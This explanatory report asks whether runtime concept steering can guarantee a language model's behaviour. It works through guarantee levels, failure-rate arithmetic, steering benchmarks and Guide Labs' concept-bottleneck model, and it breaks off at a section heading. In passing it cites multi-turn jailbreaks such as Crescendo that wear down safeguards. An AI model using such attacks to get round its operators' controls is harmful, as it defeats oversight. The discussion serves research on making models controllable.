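# Can steering a language model by concept at run time guarantee its behaviour?

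## What is runtime concept control, and what would a guarantee say?

Runtime concept control, or steering for short, changes what a language model writes by editing the model's internal representation of a concept while it generates text. The concept may be a quality, such as toxicity, or a subject, such as tenancy law. Steering does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Researchers have used it to make models refuse more or fewer requests, to change their tone, to switch the language they answer in and to alter individual facts. Some companies now offer it as a way to keep deployed systems behaving as intended.

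Whether steering can guarantee a model's behaviour depends on what the guarantee covers. Suppose the operator of a lettings website wants its customer chatbot never to give legal advice on tenancy. The chatbot may arrange viewings and explain how to report a broken boiler, but it must not tell a tenant how to recover a deposit through the courts. An engineer could build several quite different systems and claim that each meets this requirement.

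### One token through the model

Suppose a tenant types that the landlord is keeping the deposit and asks what to do. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of processing steps called layers, each of which updates every list using the surrounding text. The list at a given token position and layer is called the hidden state. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per hidden state, according to Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground*, an account of a steering demonstration from an expense-management company.

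After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) writes the score of token y as ℓ_y = h·W_y, where h is the hidden state and W_y is the stored list for that token. The dot means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products. This score is the token's logit. The model turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total of the exponentials. A sampling step then picks one token, either by always taking the most probable (greedy sampling) or by a weighted draw, in which case the same question can get different answers. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the cycle. Some models fill in several blanks at once instead of writing from left to right, but they also have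 hidden states, logits and a sampling step.

A steering edit enters between the layers. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, a software framework for the purpose, define steering as any function that replaces a hidden state with another during generation, under some condition and with the weights frozen. The commonest such function is an addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the concept direction, a list of numbers that represents one concept and is as long as the hidden state, and α is the steering strength. A positive α should bring more of the concept into the text and a negative α less. The lettings site would use a direction for tenancy law with a negative strength, perhaps applied only once the conversation turns to housing. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises the observation behind the method, that many human-readable concepts,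 including truthfulness, refusal and sentiment, seem to correspond to straight-line directions in the space of hidden states.

If the edit comes after the last layer, its effect on the scores is easy to work out. The new logit is (h + αv)·W_y = ℓ_y + α(v·W_y), so each token's score changes by the steering strength times that token's alignment with the concept. If the word "landlord" had a 20% chance of coming next and the edit lowers its logit by 3 but leaves the others unchanged, its odds shrink by a factor of about 20 and its probability falls to roughly 1.2%. No finite change to a logit can bring the probability to zero, unless the sampling step discards unlikely tokens altogether. In practice engineers mostly edit earlier than this (Ramp Labs chose five layers between the 23rd and the 47th), and the later layers then transform the edit in ways that no formula this short captures.

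### Base models, chat models and training

The behaviour that the edit changes depends on how far the model has been trained. A base model has learned only to continue text. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives an example from Steerling-8B, a base model that the company Guide Labs built around named concepts. Given an opening about things to know before you start, the unsteered model drifted into advice on installing computer games on a Mac. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests and replies, so it treats the tenant's message as a question and answers it. It may also have learned to decline some questions. Nearly every commercial chatbot uses an instruction-tuned model. A steering result from a base model is therefore weaker evidence for the lettings site than it looks, because a base model has no trained habit of refusing that the edit could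 strengthen or disrupt.

Teaching a model to decline is a form of training-time alignment, which changes the weights so that the model behaves as wanted. One method is fine-tuning, in which the operator would collect some hundreds of tenancy questions, pair each with a polite refusal and train the model further on the pairs. Another is reinforcement learning from feedback, in which ratings of the model's replies determine how the weights change. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, describes training as setting the model's default behaviour and runtime methods as governing how that default applies in a particular exchange. It treats the two approaches as complements, on the ground that runtime measures can be brittle when the underlying model is poorly trained.

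### Four levels of promise

The literature has no standard terms for the different promises one could make about a steered model, so this report uses its own classification into four levels.

An edit-level guarantee describes the change made inside the network. If v has length one, an engineer can subtract from each hidden state exactly as much of v as it contains: h′ = h − (h·v)v, so h′·v = 0. This follows from the algebra, so it holds for every message in every language without testing. But it applies to only one direction at one place in the network. It does not establish that v represents tenancy law, that no other directions carry the same information, or that later layers won't rebuild what the edit removed. *ASA* (2026), a paper on steering models that call software tools, notes that an edit may also fail to change end-to-end behaviour because later layers can damp the signal it injects.

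A token-level guarantee concerns the next-token scores. For example, it might keep the probabilities of "tenancy", "eviction" and "deposit" each below one in ten thousand at every step. This is closer to what the tenant reads, but it can still let legal advice through and block acceptable replies. The reply "Write to him, allow fourteen days, then file a claim at the county court" is legal advice that uses none of the forbidden words. The reply "I cannot advise on tenancy disputes" is what the operator wants, but the guarantee would almost rule it out because it contains "tenancy".

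The operator's sentence, that no finished reply contains legal advice on tenancy, is a text-level guarantee. Somebody has to decide what counts as advice, for example whether it includes remarking that most people in this position start with a letter. At scale, an automatic judge makes that decision, so the guarantee becomes one about the judge's verdicts. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) detects harmful replies with a combination of refusal patterns and a list of unsafe keywords. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model that scores each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counts scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, more of the same replies would have counted as harmful for some models.

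An outcome-level guarantee would cover the effects of the text as well, and would mean that no tenant loses money or a home through relying on the chatbot. The outcome can be bad even when every reply meets the text-level standard, because a tenant whom the chatbot turns away may miss a filing deadline. Conversely, bad advice does no damage if nobody follows it. No edit to a hidden state can guarantee the outcome, because too much depends on the tenant, the landlord and the court.

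A guarantee at one level does not imply a guarantee at the level above it, and loose wording can easily hide the gap. Xu and colleagues write that steering achieves precise behavioural control, which is a claim about the text a model produces. Their formal definition covers only the step from one hidden state to another, so the claim about text needs separate evidence.

### Which inputs, how certain, over how long

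The level determines what a guarantee is about. Its strength depends on other choices, starting with the range of inputs it covers. "Never" covers every message that anyone could type, including messages from people trying to make the chatbot fail. Liu and colleagues define safety as the lowest probability of staying safe against any adversary who can watch the conversation and choose the next message accordingly. But they limit that adversary to small changes to a reference message, with a maximum of five characters in their main tests. They acknowledge that their formal guarantee does not cover Crescendo, an attack that gradually leads a model to forbidden material over several turns, although they also tested against it. A proof for "every input" usually has a limit of this kind, so the reader has to check which inputs it covers.

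The alternative is to assume a known distribution, such as last year's customer messages. The guarantee then describes an average over messages like those. If nobody last year asked for a short story in which a solicitor explains how to sue for a deposit, the guarantee is little help in predicting how the model will respond to a tenant who asks for one.

Because the model samples its words, one clean answer to a question does not show that the next will be clean. Angell and colleagues put the same 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open models and drew 10,000 replies to each. With a single greedy reply, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests; over 10,000 draws, it did so at least once for 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The exact figures depend on the judge, since a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless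 reply in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the requests even if every reply were harmless. Even so, the operator of a system that samples its words can usually promise only that unwanted answers will be rare, not that they will never occur, and can bound their rate only statistically, by testing.

Anyone stating a failure rate also needs to explain where the chance comes from. A failure rate of 0.1% could mean that every tenancy question has a one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing legal advice, or that one question in a thousand draws it every time. The average is the same, but in the second case a tenant who finds one of those questions can reuse it at will and share it with others.

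The last choice is whether the guarantee covers one response or a whole conversation. If each response independently has a 0.1% chance of giving the advice, the chance that at least one of 100 responses gives it is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. The following figures for other rates and lengths also assume independence.

| Failure rate per response | At least one failure in 10 | In 100 | In 1,000 |
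|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An operator who wants 99% of 100-response conversations to contain no failures therefore needs a per-response failure rate near 0.01%, ten times stricter than the rate that looked acceptable for a single reply. More traffic also makes a failure more likely. Angell and colleagues note that a model with a one-in-a-million failure rate and a million queries a day will produce a harmful output about once a day.

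Real responses are not independent, so the true chance of at least one failure may differ from 9.5%. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety over many turns, relies on the union bound. Under this rule, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances, however the failures depend on one another. Here that sum is 100 × 0.1% = 10%. The chance could be as low as 0.1% if the same few conversations failed at every turn. So 9.5% is close to the worst case, provided the rate is 0.1% at every turn.

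That proviso is the weak point, because a rate measured on opening questions may not hold at turn 40, after a persistent tenant has spent 39 turns working up to a request. Liu and colleagues cite a result in which the Crescendo attack succeeded almost every time against commercial models in fewer than ten turns. Their own calculation uses the worst case at each turn. If a model stays safe with probability at least 95% at each turn, whatever came before, its guaranteed chance of staying safe throughout is the product of those probabilities, which is 60% over ten turns and 8% over fifty. An operator who insists on 90% can allow only two turns. Liu and colleagues also construct a memoryless system for which this product is exact, so nobody can prove a better general bound without assuming something about how conversations unfold.

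A guarantee can be specified for a whole conversation. One specification in *Lumos* (2025), a paper on certifying language-model systems, counts a three-turn conversation as a success only if all three responses are safe. A harder version chooses each new question based on whether the model complied with the previous one.

### Why an operator might want it

Steering appeals to operators largely for practical reasons. The usual way to fix a misbehaving model is to collect examples, retrain, check and repeat. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) contrasts this loop with an intervention that takes effect at once and needs no fine-tuning. Guide Labs has a product to promote, and its claim applies only after someone has found the right concept. Even so, there is a need for faster fixes. Ko, Fang and colleagues argue in *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) that taking a live model down for retraining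 would badly disrupt everyone who depends on it. They describe a plug-in that lets operators edit hidden states inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Tenancy law also changes over time and differs between jurisdictions, so a rule fixed in training may be out of date or wrong for the place where it is applied.

Steering is also easy to undo. With α set to zero, the next reply comes from the original model, though any steered text already in the conversation can still influence it. Steering slows the model modestly. When Xu and colleagues applied three directions at every layer of a small model handling many requests at once, it kept 81% of its normal speed on short outputs and 91% on long ones. Their directions were all zeros, so the test measured the computing overhead but not the quality of steered text.

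The operator needs access to the model's internals, which a business that rents a model over the internet will not have unless the provider offers it. With access, one copy of a model can serve many customers under different rules. In the plug-in that Ko and colleagues describe, each request can override the default direction, strength and choice of layers, so the lettings site could suppress tenancy law while a tenants' advice charity using the same copy leaves it alone. Fine-tuning would require training and storing a separate set of weights, or at least a separate add-on, for each customer. This flexibility complicates any guarantee, because a test result applies only to the direction, strength and layers tested, and would not cover a customer who halves the strength.

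## How is a concept found and steered in an ordinary model, and how well does it work on average?

All of this assumes the engineer already has a concept direction. An ordinary chat model contains no entry labelled "tenancy law", so someone has to estimate the direction from examples and then choose an edit that uses it. The estimation method and the edit both affect how often steering works.

### Estimating a direction

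The simplest method takes the difference between two averages. The engineer collects some texts that contain the concept and some that do not, runs them through the model and records the hidden states at one layer. The direction is then

v = (mean hidden state with the concept) − (mean hidden state without it)

Suppose hidden states had only three numbers and averaged (2, 5, 1) on tenancy texts and (2, 1, 4) on other texts. The difference is (0, 4, −3). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0, 0.8, −0.6). The first number is zero because its average is the same for both sets of texts.

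*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of steering methods, used 72 texts of each kind per concept. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes the same subtraction for refusal, taking the average state at the last token of prompts that the model refuses and subtracting the average for prompts that it answers. The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including accidental ones. If the tenancy texts happen to be angrier than the rest, part of v will represent anger.

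Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use a more elaborate estimator called a Recursive Feature Machine. It starts from labelled prompts, as few as 64 per concept, with label 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. At each layer it fits a predictor of the label, which compares a new hidden state x with each training state z using the similarity

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

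The constant L sets how fast similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M sets how much each direction counts towards that distance. At first, M weights all directions equally. After fitting the predictor f, the algorithm calculates the gradient ∇f at each training state, which gives the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. It then replaces M with the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the training states, so that influential directions count for more, and fits the predictor again. After several rounds, it takes the top eigenvector of M, the direction that influenced the predictions most, as the concept direction.

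The predictor can follow curved boundaries between texts with and without the concept, which a difference of means cannot. The edit is still a simple addition, applied at every layer and token. MIT News reported that a later version of the work, covering 512 concepts, appeared in *Science* in February 2026.

### Editing the hidden state

Once the engineer has a direction, they can use either of the two edits introduced earlier. Addition, h′ = h + αv, shifts every hidden state by the same amount, however much of the concept it already contains. Projection, h′ = h − (h·v)v, removes exactly the amount of the concept that the state contains. In the three-number example, the state (1, 3, −1) contains 3 units of v, and projection turns it into (1, 0.6, 0.8), which contains none. Addition with α = −3 would have the same effect on that state, but it would push a state containing only half a unit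 down to −2.5, perhaps further than any text the model normally processes would. Projection avoids this overshoot but can only remove a concept, so to make the chatbot decline tenancy questions, the lettings site would also need to add something, such as a refusal direction.

Clamping starts from a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the version for Google's Gemma 2 models. An encoder computes one activation for each dictionary entry, or feature, and sets any below a learned threshold to zero. A decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction and adds the results to approximate the original state. Training rewards a close approximation and penalises the number of non-zero activations. Nobody specifies the concepts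 in advance, so someone must work out afterwards what each feature stands for, usually from the texts that activate it. Anthropic researchers used such a feature to make Claude repeatedly mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

To clamp feature f at a value α, the software encodes the hidden state x, overwrites the activation z_f with α and decodes the result. It then adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce in the first place. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

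x′ = x + (α − z_f)d_f

where d_f is the feature's direction. Clamping is therefore an addition whose strength depends on how active the feature already was. Clamping to zero suppresses the feature, but only as far as the encoder detected it. If the activation fell below the threshold, z_f is already zero and the edit does nothing, even though some of the direction may be present.

All of these edits can spoil answers that needed no correction. With a refusal direction switched on permanently, one small model declined to name two countries that use the euro. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, therefore add a gate:

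h′ = h + g·αv, where g is 1 if the condition is met and 0 otherwise

The condition has its own direction c, estimated from examples of prompts that should trigger the edit. The gate compares the hidden state's alignment with c against a threshold chosen by searching over the training prompts. Once the gate opens, the edit applies to every later token. The lettings site could build c from tenancy questions and use a refusal direction as v.

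Lee and colleagues tested the gate on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. On Qwen 1.5 Chat, refusals rose from 45.8% to 90.7% for harmful prompts and from zero to 2.2% for harmless ones. On Hermes 2 Pro, they rose from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones. The first model still did not refuse roughly one harmful prompt in eleven, and the second did not refuse one in six. A gate also adds a new way to fail, because any question it misses goes to the unsteered model.

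Legal advice may be a hard case for a gate. Lee and colleagues also made a model answer on only one subject and refuse everything else. This worked less well for legal opinions than for hate speech, and they attribute the difference to hate speech being more distinct in meaning from the other categories. A lettings chatbot has to make an even finer distinction, between advice on a tenancy dispute and everyday talk about tenancies.

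An engineer can also raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens directly, without changing the hidden states. No later layer can undo this edit, so it gives a token-level guarantee, but it has the weakness already noted for lists of forbidden words. Adding αv after the last layer is the same kind of edit, except that the concept direction, rather than a list, determines which tokens' logits rise or fall.

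### AxBench: the methods against plain prompting

An operator can ask a model for different behaviour by putting an instruction at the top of the conversation. Wu and colleagues compared steering with such instructions and with fine-tuning. They used two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and edited each at two layers. For each of the four combinations of model and layer, they drew 500 concepts from a public list of sparse-autoencoder features.

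The steered model answered ten everyday instructions per concept, with the aim of working the concept into answers that would not normally contain it. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three measures: how well it incorporated the concept (the concept score), how well it addressed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c), which is zero if any of them is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. For each steering method and concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best on five instructions and reported the result on the other five. For the comparison with prompting, another language model wrote the prompt.

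The table gives averages over the four settings. The detection column shows how well each method recognises a concept in existing text. It is the probability that a text containing the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with a small add-on (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
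| Direction trained for detection and steering together (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored highest, and its lead grew with model size. The strongest steering method was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced themselves. On the 9-billion-parameter model, its best score was 0.63, compared with about 1.07 for prompting.

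At least 76% of the answers steered by difference of means left out the concept, ignored the instruction or were not fluent, even with the strength tuned for each concept. This follows from the average score of 0.239. Any answer with no zero among its three ratings has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so the share of such answers cannot exceed the average score. The same calculation gives a failure rate of at least 11% for prompting.

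A linear probe recognised concepts almost as well as any method tested but was nearly useless for steering. If the vendor of a steering product shows that it can detect tenancy law inside a model, that is therefore only weak evidence that it can steer the model on that subject.

Raising the strength did not solve the problem, because with every method a stronger edit made the answers less responsive to the instruction. At the earlier layers, even the concept score rose and then fell as the strength increased.

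Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the comparison was unfair to sparse autoencoders, partly because automatically generated labels often misdescribe what a feature does. They matched features to the tags that users had put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, including one on law, and chose a strength for each feature. With better labels, the features scored close to LoRA fine-tuning, though still below prompting. They also point out that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection matters if the aim is to understand hidden states, but much less to an operator, who can use whichever method works.

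A stronger reservation is that AxBench measures how well a method inserts a concept, while the lettings site needs to keep one out. Lee and colleagues tested something closer to this, and their gate restricted a model to one subject better than a prompt did for most of the subjects they tried. However, their prompt was a simple instruction, and they did not use AxBench's scoring. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, a co-author of the *Science* paper, told MIT News that steering can activate concepts in ways that prompting cannot. That may well be true of some concepts, and AxBench's average over 500 of them does not rule it out.

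### Which hidden states the direction comes from

Simple steering may be weak partly because of the examples used to build the direction. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the edit the same and varied only the hidden states used to build the direction. They tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing. They counted a steered answer as a success if it showed the target behaviour and remained readable.

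For an emoji-heavy style, the source text could be a request to use emoji, the request followed by an emoji-filled answer, or the answer alone. The researchers used either the hidden state at the final token or the average of the hidden states over all tokens. The success rates below are averages over the three models.

| Source text | Final token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0.476 | 0.333 |
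| Request and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer alone | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source contains no example of the behaviour. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that at the end of a request the model is about to produce the behaviour, so its hidden state carries information that leads to it. After the answer, the state records something already written, which is easy to detect but less useful for changing what comes next. This would also help explain why the probe in AxBench detected so well and steered so badly. The difference-of-means directions in AxBench came from answers that contained the concept when nobody had asked for it, which resembles the weakest source in the table, so the way they were made may account for some of their poor performance.

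The ranking differs on Qwen2.5-7B, where averaging over the request and answer together did slightly better (0.527) than using only the final token of the request (0.506). The rates are also biased upward, because each is the best result from a search over layers and strengths.

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, found a similar sensitivity in the 512-concept benchmark, which covers five classes of concept: fears, moods, personas, academic experts and people devoted to a particular place. Every prompt to a chat model ends with a few formatting tokens that mark where the reply begins, and the direction can come from the hidden state at any of them. On Llama-3.1-8B, with Recursive Feature Machines used throughout, directions from one of these tokens successfully steered the model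 towards 74.5% of the fears. Directions from the token used in the earlier work succeeded for only 10.3% of the fears but 99% of the moods.

The earlier choice of token steered 49.3% of concepts on average across the five classes. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose, at each layer, the token that drew most heavily on the phrase introducing the concept, and steered 78.2%. They reached about 95% by also changing the training labels and the choice of layers. A reported failure to steer a concept may therefore be due more to the method than to the model. For the lettings site, this also means that a method that works on moods needs testing again on tenancy law.

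### FLAS: learning the edit itself

Even with better examples, the edit still moves every hidden state in the same direction. UC San Diego's press release on the *Science* paper, *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, lists adapting the steering to specific inputs among the next steps. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Flow-based Activation Steering (FLAS).

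FLAS trains a small extra network that takes in the current hidden states and a written description of the concept, and outputs a velocity, meaning a direction and speed of movement. The original model's weights stay fixed. The software moves the hidden state a short way along that velocity, asks the network for a new velocity at the new position, and repeats:

h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N)·u(h_k, kT/N, c)

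Here u is the velocity, c the concept description, N the number of steps and T the total flow time, which sets the steering strength. Jin and colleagues mostly use three steps and T = 2. With a constant velocity, the steps would add up to a single addition of strength T, so ordinary steering is a special case. In practice the path curves, and different tokens move in quite different directions. Restricting FLAS to one step lowered its score on the smaller model from 1.015 to 0.837.

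The network was trained on about 16,000 AxBench concepts. Because it takes a description as input, an operator can type in a concept that was absent from training and steer towards it at once. Jin and colleagues tested this on 100 such concepts with ten instructions each, and describe FLAS as the first learned method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. It scored 1.015 against 0.762 for prompting on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and 1.113 against 1.091 on the 9-billion-parameter model.

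The first of these leads is large, but the second, 0.022, is too small to be strong evidence. On the smaller model, the standard error from testing only 100 concepts was 0.024, and a similar error on the larger one would be bigger than the lead itself. The two methods may also have been tested on different concepts. AxBench's held-out list has not been released, so Jin and colleagues drew their own and copied the prompting scores from earlier papers. On the other hand, FLAS ran at one fixed strength, while the older steering methods had theirs tuned for each concept. On this evidence, learned steering has overtaken prompting on a small model and roughly caught up with it on a somewhat larger one.

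FLAS behaves better on average, but it is also slower and harder to inspect. It increased generation time by 52% on the smaller model and 39% on the larger, while adding a fixed direction took almost no extra time. An engineer using h + αv can state in advance exactly what the edit will be for any message, which is the simplest guarantee about an edit. FLAS gives up that guarantee because its edit is computed by a network with 98 million or 255 million trained parameters, which the engineer has to run to find out what the edit will be.

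The scores also do not measure whether an answer is true. In one published example, FLAS steered the smaller model towards numerical references as the model explained why city dwellers cannot see the stars. The answer said that 181,000 artificial lights illuminate the night sky, attributed this to a US government agency, and mentioned $1,200 in environmental damage. It scored 1.2. The prompted model gave an ordinary account of light pollution without the numbers and scored zero.

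### How many answers fail

An average score above 1 doesn't show how many answers failed, which matters to an operator. An average of 1.113 could come from a method that never scores zero, or from one that scores a perfect 2 on 56% of answers and zero on the other 44%.

For the smaller model, Jin and colleagues also published the standard deviation of the scores, 0.495 over about 1,000 answers, which narrows the possible share of zeros. Each score is the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, so it can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. An average of 1.015 with that standard deviation is possible only if between 11% and 19% of the scores are zero. So even the best-scoring method on this benchmark failed outright on at least one answer in ten.

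Scores also varied more between instructions for the same concept (a standard deviation of 0.427) than between the averages for different concepts (0.241), so a concept's average score is a poor guide to how well steering will work on the next message. With only ten instructions per concept, the benchmark also provides little evidence about rare failures, since ten successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%. It provides even less evidence about the worst case, because the instructions come from a general-purpose set, which includes a question about looking after a wooden table, and nobody wrote them to defeat the edit.

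## What does a model built from named concepts guarantee?

To steer an ordinary model, one must first estimate which direction represents the concept, and a poor estimate leads to poor steering. Guide Labs avoided this step in Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, by choosing a list of named concepts first and then training the model to compute with them. In its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company promised control over individual concepts at run time and presented it as a replacement for thousands of safety training examples. Concept 12348 on the list, "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations", covers the lettings site's subject, and Nguyen uses it in a demonstration.

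### A layer of labelled concepts

The design builds on the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Madsen and colleagues describe such a model as first scoring an input for a set of labelled concepts, then predicting the answer from those scores alone. For example, a model that routes letters to council departments might score each letter for noise, rent and repairs, then choose a department from weighted sums of the three scores. A clerk who sees that the rent score is wrong can correct it, which may change the choice of department.

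Writing text takes more than any list of labelled concepts can hold. Ismail and colleagues therefore extended the design in 2024 with unlabelled concepts, which the model works out for itself during training. Steerling-8B has both kinds. Its concept module sits between the last of its 32 layers and the step that scores the tokens, and writes the hidden state h as

h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is the part from 33,732 labelled concepts, û the part from 101,196 unlabelled ones, and ε the remainder. Each labelled concept c has a vector K_c, learned in training, and an activation k_c between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from h. k̂ is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its activation, and û has the same form. In the finished model, only the 32 most active labelled concepts and the 128 most active unlabelled ones contribute at any position.

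Guide Labs generated the labels automatically. One language model tagged 44 million passages of text, clustering software grouped about 14 million distinct tags into concepts, and a smaller model labelled the 11 billion passages of the training corpus. Each label applies to a whole passage, so training requires only that a concept activate somewhere in a passage with its label. If a concept's activation is 0.5 at each of three tokens, the passage's score for that concept is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

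### Splitting a token's score

The scoring step multiplies the hidden state by the stored list W_y for each token, so a sum of three parts in the hidden state becomes a sum of three parts in the logit:

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

The first part is the sum of one term for each labelled concept. Suppose the tenant has asked about the deposit and the reply so far is "You can take him to". The token "court" has a logit of 3.3, of which 1.5 comes from the tenancy-law concept, 0.5 from other labelled concepts, 1.0 from unlabelled ones and 0.3 from the remainder. Deleting the tenancy-law term lowers the logit to exactly 1.8. An engineer can calculate this without running the edited model, which isn't possible for an edit halfway through an ordinary network.

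But the guarantee covers only the logit of 1.8, not which word the model chooses. If the nearest rival is "task", with a logit of 1.6 to which the tenancy concept contributes nothing, "court" is still more likely. With only these two candidates, the probability of "court" falls from 85% to 55%, so greedy sampling still chooses it.

The software also has to hold the remainder fixed when it deletes the term. Madsen and colleagues define the remainder as h − k̂ − û, the part of h that the concepts don't account for, so recomputing it after the deletion would add the missing 1.5 back.

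Exactness under that definition is easy to achieve. For any model and any list of vectors, the hidden state equals some combination of those vectors plus a remainder, and the logits split just as exactly. The split is useful only if the concepts account for most of each logit and mean what their labels suggest. Both conditions depend on training, and only tests can establish whether they hold.

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a token's logit comes from concepts, using a ratio called concept contribution. It adds the absolute values of the labelled and unlabelled concept parts, then divides by the same sum with the remainder included. The model scored 0.876 after the second of its three training stages. Unlabelled concepts count in full, so this score does not mean that named concepts explain 88% of each prediction. In the "court" example the ratio is 3.0/3.3, or 0.91, although labelled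 concepts supply only 2.0 of the 3.3. Ignoring signs can also mislead. If the labelled part were +4, the unlabelled part −4 and the remainder +1, the concepts would cancel and the whole logit would come from the remainder, yet the ratio would be 0.89.

Some evidence suggests that the remainder matters little in practice. When Guide Labs deleted it from the trained model, scores on several benchmark tasks barely changed. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without a remainder from the start, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with one. They kept the remainder, so the model still has a channel that nobody has labelled.

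### What the developers claim

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training produces five properties. They define these properties relative to a particular kind of explanation and a particular family of edits.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts take part in computing the logit |
| Agreement | The predicted change in a logit is within a tolerance ξ of the actual change |
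| Validity | Training has prepared the model for edits of this kind |
| Interpretation | Each label accurately describes what its concept encodes |
| Coverage | The explained parts make up at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, with the rest stated openly |

The architecture guarantees nativeness, and for deletions inside the concept module it also guarantees agreement with a tolerance of zero. The other three conditions have to be tested empirically. The definition also doesn't set a value for ζ, so whether a model qualifies depends partly on the value someone chooses.

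Madsen and colleagues describe their claim as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model. The guarantee is also limited because all five conditions concern a token's logits and the concepts behind them. A model could meet all five and still give tenants legal advice while its tenancy concept was switched off. In the terms used for the lettings site, the definition offers an edit-level guarantee and, at a single step, a token-level one.

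### Adding a concept and taking one away

Guide Labs tests a steering method that adds a concept, unlike the deletion in the "court" example. The addition is the same kind as in an ordinary model. The software adds the direction e_c, which is K_c scaled to length one, with strength γ at every layer from a chosen one onwards, but only at positions the model has not yet filled. Steerling-8B writes in blocks of 64 tokens, all initially blank, and in Guide Labs' benchmark runs it filled one blank per step, starting where it was most confident.

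The same strength would affect some concepts far more than others, so the software sets γ separately for each:

γ = τ / (largest value of e_c·W_y over all tokens y)

The target τ is the same for every concept. With τ = 6, a concept whose direction can raise some token's logit by 2 per unit of strength gets γ = 3, and one whose direction can raise a logit by only 0.5 gets γ = 12. This calculation describes a single addition that goes straight to the scoring step. The real procedure adds the direction again at each layer, and the layers in between transform their inputs. So τ helps to choose comparable strengths, but it does not predict how far any logit will move. The exact split cannot predict this either, because it can only explain the logits after an injection.

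Suppression, which the lettings site needs, combines two edits. One is the same injection with a negative γ. The other acts on the logits directly. The obvious version would lower each token v by its alignment with the concept, e_c·W_v, times a strength s. However, some tokens have a negative alignment, and subtracting a negative number raises their logits. If a word's alignment is −1.5 and s is 2, its logit goes up by 3 and its odds grow about twentyfold, although it has nothing to do with the subject. When Madsen and colleagues suppressed a concept for academic and commercial publishing in this way, "problem" and "breakpoints" were among the words that gained. They therefore apply a gate, the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

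ℓ_v ← ℓ_v − s·ReLU(e_c·W_v)

Words aligned with the concept now fall by a known amount, and the logits of the rest stay where they were.

This is a token-level guarantee, with the weaknesses already noted for lists of forbidden words. The amount subtracted does not depend on the activation k_c, so if "landlord" is among the aligned words, the mask penalises it in "the landlord will meet you at the flat at noon" as much as in a paragraph on deposits. Nguyen instead describes suppression as deleting the concept's activation inside the module, as in the "court" example. That edit removes only what the concept was contributing, so it is gentler but has no effect when the advice comes from elsewhere in the model.

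### Where the subject can survive

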